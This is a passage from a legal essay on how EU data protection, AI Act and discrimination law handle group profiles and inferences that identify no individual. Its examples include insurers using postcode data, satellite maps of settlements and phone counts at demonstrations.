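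The Court of Justice has read the GDPR's rule on automated decisions broadly. In 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did, which is almost a textbook case of group inference. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. The Court held that producing the score was already an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could have said that its decision wasn't automated because a clerk made it.

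A February 2025 ruling partly addresses the worry that people never learn which categories companies put them in. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that the company might only need to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. An applicant refused because of her postcode could then learn that she would have been accepted at another address.

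But the article covers only decisions about individuals. A bank that closes its branch in a poor district because of a profile of that district has made a decision about a place, which the article does not cover. The word "solely" also leaves room for evasion, since a company can have an employee look at each refusal, although supervisory authorities insist that the employee must have real influence on the result.

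### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 prohibits the use of personal data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. The Court of Justice has extended this prohibition to data that do not state such facts but allow them to be inferred.

Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, began in Lithuania, where the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation refused to file a declaration of private interests. The country's ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. Although a partner's name is not sensitive in itself, readers can often deduce an official's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that allows this deduction falls under Article 9.

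Two later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that visits to certain websites can reveal sensitive facts, and that the prohibition applies even if the conclusion is wrong or the company did not want to draw it. In 2024 it ruled that a German pharmacy was handling health data when customers ordered medicines online, although a customer might have been buying for somebody else. Some probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

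These rulings give a person substantial protection once a sensitive group profile is attached to her. An insurer cannot avoid Article 9 by saying it only inferred the sensitive information. But the rulings concern data about identifiable people. Article 9 does not apply to a map showing that 30 per cent of the people on a street belong to a minority faith if the street is large enough that nobody is identifiable, even if the map puts members of that faith in danger.

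The Court has also not said how probable an inference must be for the data behind it to count as sensitive. If 90 per cent of a district's residents share a faith, a delivery company can infer the religion of each customer there with 90 per cent confidence from their address. Treating the company's address list as sensitive for that reason may make almost any address list sensitive. But if the list is not sensitive, it is hard to explain why data about a medicine order is, when the medicine may be for the customer's mother.

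Solove thinks the law has no good way to treat data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. If the law counts all such data as sensitive, the special category grows to include nearly all data. If it does not, companies can infer the same facts from data outside the category. He supports this with research in which Facebook likes predicted political party with 85 per cent accuracy, race with 95 per cent and drug use with 65 per cent.

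These numbers probably overstate how accurate the predictions were. They appear to come from a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who gave a model one person from each of two groups and measured how often it could tell which was which. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so 65 per cent is a weak result, and even 95 per cent does not mean that 95 of every 100 labels are right. But models have improved a great deal since then, and Solove's dilemma does not depend on any particular figure. In an earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argued that the law should look at how data is used and the risk of harm instead of sorting data by type. That would suit group profiles better, since almost all of their danger comes from how they are used.

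### Data that are personal only for some

Whether a person is identifiable can also depend on who holds the data. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took control of Banco Popular Español in 2017 and later invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code on each in place of a name. Only the SRB could link the codes to people.

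*Pseudonymisation* means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. Five people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data once they reached Deloitte, and in 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

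The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on two points, but agreed with the lower court on a third. It held that the comments related to the people who wrote them, with no need to analyse purpose or effect, because opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them (CJEU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). It also held that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. That duty arises when the data are collected, so it depends on whether the SRB could identify people, which it obviously could. But the Court rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everybody. If a recipient cannot realistically identify anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's, and the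 Court said the two must have the same meaning.

Chiara sees this as confirming earlier rulings and derives several conditions from the judgment. The sender must take measures that prevent anyone from linking the data to people, and the recipient must be unable to undo those measures or identify people in another way. The recipient must also not pass the data on to somebody who can do either. If it does, the data can become personal again, even if the recipient did not know what the next holder was able to do.

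Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to an analytics company that cannot decode them. The company works out the rate of an illness in each postcode and sells the table. Before this ruling, a cautious company would have assumed that the GDPR covered its work on the records, even if the finished table was anonymous. Now the GDPR may not apply to either the company's work on the records or the table. The hospital still needs a legal ground for sharing the records and has to tell patients who the recipient is, but a patient who objects to the table would have to raise it with the hospital.

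The company may still hold personal data, because detailed health records with a postcode, a sex and a date of birth can often be matched to a person. Under the judgment, the records are not personal data for the company only if the risk of identification is insignificant, for instance because identification is illegal or would take a disproportionate effort. Chiara adds that a company working on the hospital's behalf might have to be judged from the hospital's point of view, although the Court did not decide this. A recipient that wants to avoid the GDPR therefore has a reason to receive less detail, which protects individual patients but hardly affects a table of postcodes.

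### A new definition, proposed and resisted

On 19 November 2025, less than three months after the ruling, the European Commission proposed writing a version of it into Article 4 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's data rules. Under the proposed text, information about a person is "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because someone else can identify that person. It would also not become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. The rule about later recipients seems to go further than the Court did.

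The Board and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to a proposal to let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because the Commission would then be able to determine the law's scope.

Supporters of a narrower definition want authorities to concentrate on serious risks. *Simplification that Delivers* (June 2026), a report by the data policy think tank CIPL, argues that reading "personal data" and "special categories" too broadly uses up limited compliance resources without protecting people better. This concern is reasonable when a company holds coded data it will never decode, but it is less persuasive for group profiles, because the risk they pose does not depend on whether the holder can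 identify anyone.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, had dropped the new definition from their drafts by February 2026. In April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) instead proposed a separate article on pseudonymisation, under which the Board would give an opinion on when coding data prevents recipients from identifying people. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

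The Commission had also wanted to change the structure of Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of that change from an early Council text. The April note kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but explained that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An insurer could then argue more easily that it needs software to refuse people.

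A less noticed part of the Council's position may matter more for group inferences than the definition. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) criticises a new Article 88bis, saying it would generally presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and run AI, so they would not need consent. White describes the same part more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground and the need for safeguards. The April draft had left such an article out, reasoning that authorities already accepted this use of legitimate interest and that a new provision would add nothing.

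If the April draft was right about that, noyb exaggerates the change. But training a model means learning patterns about categories of people from records about some of them, so a firmer legal ground for training would make group profiles easier to produce. Keeping the definition of personal data does not prevent this, because the definition never covered most of those profiles.

The Council has to negotiate the law with the European Parliament, where the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility. Tar (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that the committees' first draft appeared on 13 July, with negotiations on amendments due after the summer. In early December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks within the Parliament had paused because its largest group, the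 centre-right EPP, was divided. The federation wants further simplification and has an interest in presenting the delay as a problem, but there is no sign that the Parliament has agreed a position. Until it does, the final talks cannot start and the 2016 definition remains in force.

### Too wide or too weak?

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued in *The law of everything* (2018) that the existing definition of personal data may come to cover almost all information. One of her examples was the Eindhoven project to influence people in nightlife streets, which Taylor also studied. Purtova argued that even a record of rainfall could be personal data there, since it was collected to assess people and changed how they were treated. As sensors spread and identification gets easier, less information will fall outside the definition.

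On this reading, the postcode table would be personal data for an insurer that intends to use it on applicants. Purtova saw this as a problem because she thought a law with such demanding duties could not work if it applied to everything. She also thought people needed protection against harm from information, whether or not it was personal.

The Court has since given Purtova's critics some support. Chiara points out that in *EDPS v SRB* the Court said the concept of personal data is not unlimited, because a person must still be identified or identifiable. But this does not refute Purtova's reading of the insurer's table, since an insurer can identify its applicants.

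In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute accepted that many inferences about people count as personal data, but called them "economy class" data because the rights attached to them are so weak. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice had ruled on a case about migrants in the Netherlands who wanted to see the legal analysis behind decisions on their residence permits. It held that the facts about them in the file were personal data but that the analysis was not. In *Nowak*, the Court later held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, but added that the candidate could not use the right to correct data to change wrong answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that people can check the data used to assess them much better than they can check the assessment itself.

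Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and the method are reliable. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards.

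The two positions are compatible, because Purtova is concerned with how much information the law covers, while Wachter and Mittelstadt are concerned with what the law does for people once it applies. Judging by the insurer's table, widening the definition of personal data would probably not achieve much by itself. If the claims rate were personal data about everyone in the postcode, each resident could ask for a copy of the same number. But a resident could not have it corrected by proving that she is healthy, since it would still be true of the postcode. It is also unclear what it would mean to erase her from an average that never included her record.

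A right to reasonable inferences fits the problem better because it covers the pattern as well as the person's file. The insurer would have to defend using postcodes at all, and show that a difference between 12 and 8 per cent justifies refusing everyone in the worse postcode. If it failed, it would probably have to stop using postcodes this way for all applicants, including those who never complained. Somebody would still have to decide which grounds are acceptable, and insurers and their customers may disagree.

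However, the proposal protects a person only when a company draws an inference about them. People would still have no claim over a published table that nobody applies to a named individual, or over the leaflets that reach only the healthy streets.

### The same gap in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, but many states have their own privacy laws. Solove's criticism covers both systems. American laws more often let people opt out of data use, while he describes the GDPR as requiring them to opt in. But consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data, so an insurer may not need it for every use. Opting out or declining to opt in doesn't help much if the company can infer what a person has declined to tell it.

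California goes further than most states on inferences about individuals. Its main privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of a consumer, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can generally ask to see such inferences. But the law excludes "aggregate consumer information", which it defines as information about a group or category of consumers that nobody can reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. A shopper in California could therefore ask a retailer whether it has marked her as probably pregnant, but she could not use that right to obtain the shopping pattern behind that inference.

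## How the law applies to street images, satellite maps and crowd movements

Data from cameras, satellites and phones can go through the same stages as an insurer's records, but how early the GDPR stops applying depends on the sensor. For example, a city in the EU might map food delivery workers from street photographs with blurred faces, and an informal settlement from satellite images. A phone company might count the phones at a demonstration and group them by the district their owners come from.

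| | Map of couriers | Map of a settlement | Count of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the raw data personal? | Yes before blurring, sometimes afterwards | Only if somebody can link a roof to a person | Yes, and probably sensitive |
| Is the result personal? | Not if each area has many couriers | Not if it only outlines the settlement | Not if every count is large |
| Who could complain? | A courier recognisable in a photograph | A resident or landowner whom the city can identify | Anyone whose phone records the company used |
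| What would change the answer? | Smaller areas, or access to a delivery app's records | A list of addresses, or an eviction notice | A very small count, or a police request for names |

### Couriers at lunchtime

The city searches street photographs for cyclists with boxes on their backs, as Franchi and colleagues did in New York. The photographs are personal data when the cameras take them, because faces and number plates identify people. Blurring them is also a use of personal data, so the GDPR applies to the camera company at least until it has finished blurring them.

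Whether a street photograph is personal data can depend on who holds it. A stranger probably couldn't identify a rider in a green jacket photographed on a street corner at 12.14, but the delivery app has records of which rider was there. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the same picture may be personal data for the app and not for the city. It would probably be personal data for the city too if the city could lawfully obtain the app's records. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice treated that kind of legal access as a means of identifying people. Delivery apps in New York rarely comply with government requests for information, according to Franchi and colleagues. A European city that met the same refusals, and had no legal way around them, could argue that it cannot identify the riders.

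The finished map shows only how many couriers the program found in each area, so whether it is personal data depends largely on how small the areas are. Franchi and colleagues cite estimates of between 65,000 and 122,000 delivery workers in New York, which has about 777 square kilometres of land. If all of them were out at once and evenly spread, a square kilometre would contain 84 to 157 couriers, and a square 100 metres wide would contain about one. But couriers work at different hours and crowd around restaurants, so many of the small squares would be empty. Most people could not identify a single courier in a square, but a restaurant that employs only one courier could.

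A courier who wants to see or erase pictures of herself can ask whoever holds them. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a holder that can show it is unable to identify her may refuse unless she provides enough information to find her, such as a time and place. Even if her pictures are erased, the map made from the photographs will hardly change. Nobody has rights over that map, and couriers who were not photographed have no rights over the photographs either.

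An inspector may then use the map to choose a corner, stop a courier there and write down her name. His report is personal data, and she can ask for a copy, but the map he used is still about couriers in general.

### A blurred woman on her own steps

A Google Street View car photographed Maria Pia Grillo outside her home in Montreal, Canada, as she leaned forward to check her phone, with part of her breast exposed. Google's software blurred her face but left her house and her car's number plate visible. The Independent's *Woman successfully sues Google* reports that she argued in her lawsuit that people could still readily identify her from the number plate.

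A woman sued Google for $45,000 over Street View images of her cleavage, and in 2014 a Quebec judge, Alain Breault, awarded her $2,250. According to The Irish Times' *Google fined for Street View images of woman's cleavage*, he called his approach "European" and found that she had lost some of her modesty and dignity and had suffered malicious comments and humiliation at work. Being in public view at the time did not defeat her claim.

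Quebec's rule on pictures comes from an earlier case, *Aubry*. The privacy lawyer Éloïse Gratton quotes its test in *A picture is worth a thousand words*, saying that a person's right to her image "arises when the subject is recognizable". A European court would not be bound by this rule, but it would very likely agree that Grillo was identifiable, because under the GDPR, too, a visible number plate and house can identify someone whose face is hidden.

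*Hammedi v Cristea*, another Quebec case from 2014, extends the test. Double Aspect's *How Much Your Picture?* (2014) describes how the editor of a small newspaper published a picture of a woman wearing a niqab at a market in Québec City. Her niqab hid her face about as well as blurring would have. She argued that people could identify her because her husband's face was visible beside her. According to Gratton, the judge agreed without examining the point further.

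Both women won because someone could identify them. That test does not protect the people around them. The market picture might lead readers to think of the market as a place where Muslims shop, which could affect every other Muslim customer, but none of them could sue because none of them was in the picture. If the newspaper had cropped out the husband, his wife might have lost her claim too, even though readers could have drawn the same conclusion about the market.

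A picture without any people in it can also point to an individual. The Commission d’accès à l’information (2013), Quebec's privacy regulator, describes a complaint from a man whose house appeared on Street View with its address visible and two police cars parked in front. Viewers might assume the police had come to deal with him. The address connects the police cars to one household, and a satellite image of a house can also connect what it shows to the household living there.

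### Roofs without addresses

The sharpest commercial satellite images have 15-centimetre pixels, so a shack of 4 by 5 metres fills nearly 900 pixels and a person fills fewer than ten. Satellite images can therefore single out a household at resolutions far too coarse to show who lives there.

Some of the legal literature still focuses on the individual. *Satellite Imagery, Very High-Resolution and Processing-Intensive Image Analysis* links the risk of identification under the GDPR to sharper and more frequent images, outsourced image analysis and better facial recognition. Kannegieter (2023) writes in *Privacy and Veracity Implications of the Use of Satellite Imagery* that some satellites are already capable of facial recognition. This seems implausible for commercial images, in which a face would be about one pixel wide and the camera mostly captures the top of the head. Kannegieter's other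 example, a car in a driveway that shows when somebody is at home, is much more realistic because it requires only an address and frequent images.

Informal settlements often have no addresses. If the city cannot connect a roof in an image to the people living under it, the image is probably not personal data about them. The land register may name the owner of the ground, so the person with rights under the GDPR could be a landowner who wants the settlement removed. Arguably, the residents are still identifiable, because an official could visit them without disproportionate effort. This argument is stronger if the city plans to deal with each household than if it only wants to know how far the settlement extends.

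The finished map might show the settlement's outline, an estimate of 400 dwellings and a label such as "poor". None of this identifies anybody, so no resident could use the GDPR to see or correct the map, even if the label were wrong. The GDPR would apply if the settlement had only two or three households, or if the city numbered the roofs and matched them to a list of benefit claimants. It would also apply once an official prepared an eviction notice for a particular dwelling, but by then the city might already have decided to clear the whole site.

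Bu-Pasha and Kuusniemi (2021), in *Data protection and space*, point out that the GDPR has no separate provision on data from space. They think satellite images had raised few privacy issues until then because their resolution was relatively low. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board gives the example of a recording from a high altitude, to which the GDPR applies only if someone can relate the data to a specific person. The guidelines were written for people who operate cameras, and under this test the outline of a settlement falls outside the GDPR.

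It can also be unclear whose rules apply. EU institutions, which run the Copernicus satellite programme, follow a separate regulation with standards similar to the GDPR's. The GDPR does not normally cover the European Space Agency, an international organisation, although the agency's internal policy follows the GDPR's wording. A company outside the EU falls under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, a condition that Bu-Pasha and Kuusniemi think may not suit satellites. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor how people in the EU behave, which fits daily pictures of a camp better than a single picture of its roofs. A European company that analyses images of a settlement in Kenya is covered even though the residents live outside the EU, but only if the images are personal data.

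Bu-Pasha and Kuusniemi want a new legal framework for space data that applies worldwide. It would resolve many of these disputes about responsibility, but it would not help the settlement if it, too, protected only personal data.

Kannegieter suggests, more practically, that human rights investigators describe satellite images in their reports instead of publishing them. This would protect a family whose yard is visible, but for a group in hiding, stating the location of their camp can be as dangerous as publishing the picture. Her proposal that judges first view the images in private would protect such a group better, as long as the judges' written decision also leaves out the location.

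### Phones at a demonstration

The phone company's records are the most clearly personal data of the three, because the company knows who its subscribers are. Replacing their numbers with codes would give them little protection, since a few recorded times and locations are usually enough to single out one phone. The records are probably also sensitive, because attending a demonstration suggests a political opinion. Under the Court of Justice's rulings, it is no defence that some of the phones belonged to journalists or people waiting for a bus.

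Phone companies must also follow the EU's older ePrivacy Directive. With some exceptions, it lets them use location data only with consent or after making the data anonymous. This protects a subscriber from having her route sold under her name. Companies can still count phones by district without consent, because adding up the data is one way of making it anonymous.

Suppose the company finds 5,000 phones in the square and works out where each one usually is at night. It reports 1,200 phones from a district with 6,000 adults and 3 from a village with 90. The district count identifies nobody, but the village count may well identify someone, because people in a small village tend to know who went to the capital on Saturday. The company can solve this by combining the village's count with those of its neighbours or leaving out counts below ten. It should also avoid publishing a new table every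 few minutes, since the difference between two tables can reveal a single phone.

Even after these precautions, the table suggests that as many as one adult in five from the district joined the protest. A government could respond by sending more police there or cutting the district's budget. Anyone whose phone was in the square can complain about how the company used her records, even if she was only passing through. Her neighbours who stayed at home cannot complain, even though the extra police could stop them too.

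If the police asked for the names behind the 1,200 phones, the request would concern personal data, and the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement would govern what they did with the names. The directive bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinion. But like the GDPR, it defines profiling as using personal data to evaluate an individual, so the ban does not cover a profile of the district.

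In *The Illusion of Legal Rights*, Patil, Borikar and Venkatraman find that India's data protection law of 2023 has the same gap as European law. It limits personal data to data about an identifiable individual, so it does not protect information about how a crowd behaves.

### What "individually" leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies whether or not data are personal, and it bans some uses of AI. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two of the bans seem at first to cover group inferences.

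Article 5(1)(g) bans AI systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to work out their race, their politics, their religion or philosophical convictions, their sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. Biometric data describe physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a person's face, voice or way of walking. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including in police work.

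The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, exclude sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, from biometric categorisation. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice will have the final say on how to interpret the Act. On the Commission's reading, the ban covers a program that claims to recognise Muslims by their faces, which is unlikely to work. It does not cover a program that counts headscarves, although that method often works. Identifying couriers by their delivery boxes is also outside the ban, because a box is not biometric and being a courier is not on the list.

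The word "individually" adds another limit. The Commission considers the ban inapplicable if a system categorises a whole group "without looking at the individual". An estimate for a crowd often does not require looking at anyone. Suppose the phone company's table shows *n*<sub>*d*</sub> phones from district *d*, and the census shows that a share *s*<sub>*d*</sub> of its residents belong to a certain faith. An analyst can estimate the share of believers at the demonstration as

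Σ *n*<sub>*d*</sub>*s*<sub>*d*</sub> / Σ *n*<sub>*d*</sub>.

If 1,200 of the 5,000 phones at the protest came from a district where 70 per cent of residents belong to the faith, and the other 3,800 came from places where 5 per cent do, the estimated share of believers among the demonstrators is (840 + 190) / 5,000, or about 21 per cent. The analyst can make this estimate without labelling any individual demonstrator. The estimate will be too low if believers were more likely than their neighbours to join the protest.

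A camera system could produce the same figure by guessing each person's religion from their face and adding up the guesses. The ban would cover this even if the system kept only the total. The Commission's guidelines list attribute estimation from faces, height or skin colour as an example of individual categorisation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the guidelines differently, and treats "attribute estimation", such as counting a crowd by ethnicity, as an analysis of groups that the ban does not cover. The Commission's reading fits the wording better, because such a system has to classify each person before it can count them.

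There is a reason to treat labeling faces differently from calculating from districts: the labels can be wrong about each person and can be stored and used later, while the calculation creates no labels. But if the danger is that a government learns that a fifth of the protesters belong to a minority, both methods pose that danger.

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission notes that a profile built from other people's past crimes can fall under the ban once a system applies it to a specific individual. This is one of the few places where European guidance mentions group profiling by name.

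The Roermond project, which scored cars by how likely their occupants were to steal, would probably be illegal under this rule today. The recital explaining the ban lists nationality and type of car as examples of the relevant characteristics. The Dutch police could argue that they also considered where a car was heading, but the Commission expects any additional facts to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and driving towards a shopping centre is weak evidence that someone plans to steal.

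But the police could score car parks instead of cars, because the guidelines exclude predictions about places from the ban. An example is a system that rates areas of a city by their past burglaries so that police know where to patrol. Such a system does not assess a specific person, even if officers then check everyone they meet there. It does so only when a place's score enters someone's profile, for instance because she lives there. The ban also covers only criminal offences, so predicting who will trade without a permit would fall outside it wherever that is only an administrative offence, although the Court of Justice does not simply accept a country's own classification of the offence.

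In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act. The changes banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, but left the wording of both older bans unchanged. They also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many biometric and police tools that the Act permits. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these tools.

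A third ban, on social scoring, shows that the EU can write rules that cover groups. Article 5(1)(c) applies to the scoring of "natural persons or groups of persons" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It bans such scoring if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, an insurer obtains spending data from a bank, and an AI system then recommends refusing life insurance to a group of customers or charging them more. Ordinary underwriting with relevant data remains legal, so an insurer that uses the claims history of a postcode would have a much better defence.

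The government that cuts a district's budget because of the demonstration might violate this ban. The Commission excludes scores given to organisations if they are not based on individuals' behaviour and affect people only indirectly, such as a municipality's score that determines its budget. It would include a school's score that is based on its pupils' behaviour and directly affects them. The district's score is like the school's because it is based on what residents did, but it is also like the municipality's because the cut affects each resident only through a shared budget. If the government used a simple count of phones, it may not have used an AI system at all, and then the ban would not apply.

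## Protections that work at the level of the group

Few laws mention groups as plainly as the AI Act's ban on social scoring, but other protections can also cover a group inference that identifies nobody. Some apply once an inference has put people at a disadvantage, and others apply before anyone has drawn it. They also differ in what triggers them and who may use them. Several have the same limit as the GDPR because they rely on its definition of personal data.

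### Disadvantage on a protected ground

EU discrimination law forbids worse treatment on a fixed list of grounds, namely sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Discrimination is *direct* if the ground is the reason for the treatment. It is *indirect* if an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Neither definition mentions personal data, so a company can break the law with a profile of a street. (Protection on grounds of ethnic origin extends to housing, goods and services, while for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation it covers little beyond work.)

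An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa fixed the meters in one district to poles six or seven metres up, where customers could not read them, because it expected people there to tamper with them. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. Most residents of the district were Roma. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but the Court of Justice held in *CHEZ* (2015) that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the measure disadvantaged her too.

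A discrimination case may not need an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a firm whose director had said publicly that he would not hire "immigrants" to fit garage doors. The European Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination, although the equality body had not identified anyone the firm had turned down.

The main weakness is that the list of protected grounds is closed. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes how firmly the Court has kept it that way. The Court refused to add sickness in 2006 and obesity in 2014, though either can count if it amounts to a disability. In 2016 it rejected a claim by a retired lecturer in Ireland, whose pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. He could not have met this condition, because Ireland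 did not recognise civil partnerships until he was 64. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and would not combine the two grounds. Wachter concludes that dog owners and video gamers are unlikely to be added to the list.

Even when a protected group is affected, the effect can be hard to prove. Wachter warns that a company can form categories mixed enough to hide it. As an invented example, suppose a lender applies ten rules, each of which turns away 2 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men. A woman who learns of one rule can show a gap of only 1 percentage point. If the rules work independently, together they turn away

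1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18 per cent

of women, against about 10 per cent of men.

### Artificial immutability

Wachter focuses mainly on *algorithmic groups* that do not overlap with any protected group. Some of these groups, such as dog owners or "sad teens", make sense to people. Others are based on signals such as mouse movements or the pixels of a picture. Her examples include Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with numbers like 4A, and lenders that judged borrowers by how fast they scrolled through a website.

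The usual reasons for protecting a group hardly apply here. People in flats numbered 4A have not been historically oppressed, and the insurer does not think them inferior. If a group's membership keeps changing, it is unclear whom to compare it with. One could argue that such rules are fairer than old prejudices because they ignore sex and race.

Wachter replies that discrimination law also exists so that people can plan their lives. To do so, they need access to education, work, credit and housing, and a rough idea of how to get it. A pupil who wants to go to university, for example, can work for better grades. People can plan like this only if the criteria are reasonably stable, transparent, relevant to the decision and ethically acceptable.

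Algorithmic profiling often gives people a trait they can no more change than their age. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and identifies five sources. People may not know what the profile contains (opacity), or may know only that "online behaviour" counts, but not which behaviour is good (vagueness). The system may change its rules as it learns (instability). It may use reactions people cannot control, such as eye movements in a video interview (involuntariness and invisibility). Finally, the group may not match any concept society has, so its members cannot say what they would have to change.

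Disclosure alone does not solve this problem. An applicant who learns that software tracked her eyes can still do little about how they move. Wachter therefore puts control ahead of transparency, which most proposals for regulating algorithms emphasise.

The theory fits the example of eye movements well, but it fits less well with Vedder's example of Mary, whose red Opel and terrier put her in a high-risk class. If the insurer publishes its rule and keeps to it, she can leave that class by selling the car. Her trait is then no longer immutable, even though the rule is no better than before.

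Control is also a disputed basis for equality law. *Against Immutability*, a critique of American legal theory, argues that the traditional version of this basis brings in doubtful moral judgments about individual responsibility. People who could have changed may seem to deserve how they are treated. Wachter partly avoids this problem by leaving open when a criterion is justified. A university may select for intelligence, although nobody chooses it, and it may be wrong to expect people to give up a dog or a religion. Wachter's approach therefore depends heavily on the right to reasonable inferences, which would require a company to justify its criteria in advance.

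### Suing for people who have never met

People cannot challenge a profile they have never heard of, and few will go to court over 2 euros. An organisation can investigate the profiling and pay for the case. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body active in data protection to complain or sue on their behalf and, where national law allows, to claim compensation. Member states may also let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation.

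The Court of Justice has made it fairly easy for organisations to act without authorisation from the people affected. In a 2022 case that German consumer organisations had brought against Meta, it held that they did not have to name anyone whose data the company had misused, and that identifying a category or group of affected people could be enough. But the data must still identify those people or make it possible to identify them. An organisation could therefore challenge an insurer's use of its customers' records, but not its use of an anonymous table of claims by postcode.

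The EU's directive on representative actions, adopted in 2020 and applicable since June 2023, lets approved consumer organisations ask a court to stop a company from breaking any of several dozen EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. To get such an order, the organisation does not have to prove that any consumer lost money. It can also seek compensation, so it could combine claims over thousands of small surcharges in one action. However, the directive protects only consumers against traders, so it does not help people harmed in their work or by a public authority's enforcement.

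National law can fill part of this gap. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a system that combined government records to find people at risk of committing benefit fraud. The authorities had used it only in "problem districts". Several civil society organisations and a trade union federation brought the case. The court held that the law violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. SyRI used personal data, so the judgment does not show that a court would rule the same way on an anonymous map.

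Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher who contributed to the volume by Taylor and colleagues, supports this kind of procedural remedy. It lets an organisation complain, but only as a way for a group's members to exercise their own rights. Pagallo opposes a data protection right that the group could use against its members. He cites as a warning *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), in which the US Supreme Court let the Scouts exclude a leader because he was gay. He reads the judgment as putting the association's privacy above the leader's, although the Court based it on freedom of association.

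With a similar right over data, a group could decide whether others may collect, pass on or delete its members' data, even against the members' will. Pagallo wrote while the GDPR was still a draft. The final law kept the procedural remedy in Article 80 but let each member state decide whether organisations can act without a mandate.

### Asking in advance who will be affected

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess a plan beforehand if it is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One of the law's examples is large-scale monitoring of public places, so a company that films streets from thousands of cars would almost certainly need an assessment. The controller has to explain why it needs the data, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. Where appropriate, it must ask the people concerned or their representatives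 for their views. If a high risk remains, it has to consult the data protection authority before it starts.

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to pose a high risk to any "natural persons", but its list of what the assessment must contain mentions only risks to data subjects. A company may therefore leave out risks to street vendors whom its cameras never recorded. It also does not have to publish the assessment.

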